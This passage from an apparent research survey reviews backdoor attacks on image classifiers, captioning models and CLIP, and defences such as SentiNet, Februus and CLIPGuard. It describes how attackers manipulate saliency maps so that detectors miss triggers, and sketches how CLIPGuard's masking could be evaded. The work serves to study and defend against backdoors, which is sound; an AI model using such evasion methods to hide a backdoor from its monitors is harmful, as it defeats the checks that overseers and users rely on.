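| Accuracy in telling images with a trigger from clean ones, using SentiNet's measurements | 99% | 61–65% |
| Attack success before Februus | 100% | 99.9% |
| Attack success after Februus | 6.3% | 99.9–100% |

Given the manipulated maps, SentiNet cut out the wrong region and Februus repaired the wrong region, so the trigger stayed in the image. Februus therefore gave no protection, and it lowered the classifiers' accuracy on clean images by about seven percentage points. SentiNet's 61–65% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and it comes from only 80 test cases.

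This experiment demonstrates harm because it measures the final result, not just how far the map moved. It is still indirect evidence about CLIP and X-Shift, because the attacker changed the model's weights instead of only the image, and the attack kept the map while changing the prediction, the reverse of X-Shift. Even so, it shows that a tool can fail completely when it has only the map to detect an attack.

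A tool could use an explanation method the attacker did not expect. Noppel used backdoors that preserved the prediction to test how well manipulated maps carried over between three methods. They generally did not, except to some extent between GradCAM and a similar method, Relevance-CAM. But he also trained models that fooled all three methods at once, so switching methods helps only if the attacker has not prepared for the new one.

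Software can also miss a trigger when nobody has manipulated the map. In *Stealthy Targeted Backdoor Attacks against Image Captioning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in image-captioning models. The trigger is a faint 16×16-pixel square in the middle of an object in a 256×256-pixel image. The model then misnames the object, such as calling a dog a "cat", but describes the rest of the scene correctly. The attack succeeded on 81% to 90% of test images across several models and datasets.

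In the GradCAM examples, the heat rises around the trigger but merges with the heat already on the dog. Fan and colleagues conclude that an observer would find it hard to notice anything unusual. They judged this by eye from a few maps and did not test CLIP. The maps may well be faithful, because they highlight the trigger. A tool like Februus might remove the trigger along with the rest of the hot region, but it would also remove much of the dog the caption is supposed to describe.

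### A region-level defence for CLIP

CLIPGuard, a defence against backdoors in CLIP, also begins with a map. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, divide the image into a grid, mask one cell at a time and measure how far the image embedding moves:

$$\Delta_i=\lVert e_i-e_0\rVert$$

Here e₀ is the embedding of the full image and e_i is the embedding with cell i masked. The cells with the largest shifts are the hot part of the map. A segmentation model then outlines candidate regions in that part. CLIPGuard removes each candidate, fills the gap and measures how much the embedding and its similarity to the top predicted texts change. If the change is large enough, CLIPGuard treats the region as a trigger and keeps the repaired image.

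On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, CLIPGuard lowered the average success rate of four older backdoor attacks from 98.4% to 3.2%, while CleanCLIP left it at 50.5%. CLIPGuard also lowered accuracy on clean images from 90.0% to 84.0%.

The map mainly saves time. On a ten-category subset of ImageNet, CLIPGuard took 0.95 seconds per image with an 8×8 grid, and the attack succeeded 3.1% of the time. Searching the whole image without the map took 8.04 seconds, and the attack succeeded 5.1% of the time. With a coarse 4×4 grid, the attack succeeded 10.9% of the time, so a poor map again did worse than no map. These figures match the paper's results for attacks that use misleading words in the image, so the comparison may differ for other triggers.

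CLIPGuard is less exposed to X-Shift than a tool that uses patch-text similarity maps, because its map depends only on image embeddings, not on the final patch outputs. An attacker who understood the defence could still try to make the trigger's cells look unimportant. For example, if a trigger worked from two places at once, masking only one of them might barely change the embedding. The later step, which removes one region at a time, could miss the trigger for the same reason.

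One result suggests that the defence may cope with this better than its design implies. The attack succeeded only about 6% of the time when the trigger was blended across the entire image, even though removing a single region should not eliminate such a trigger. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested seven kinds of backdoor attack but report no test in which the attacker also tries to distort the map.
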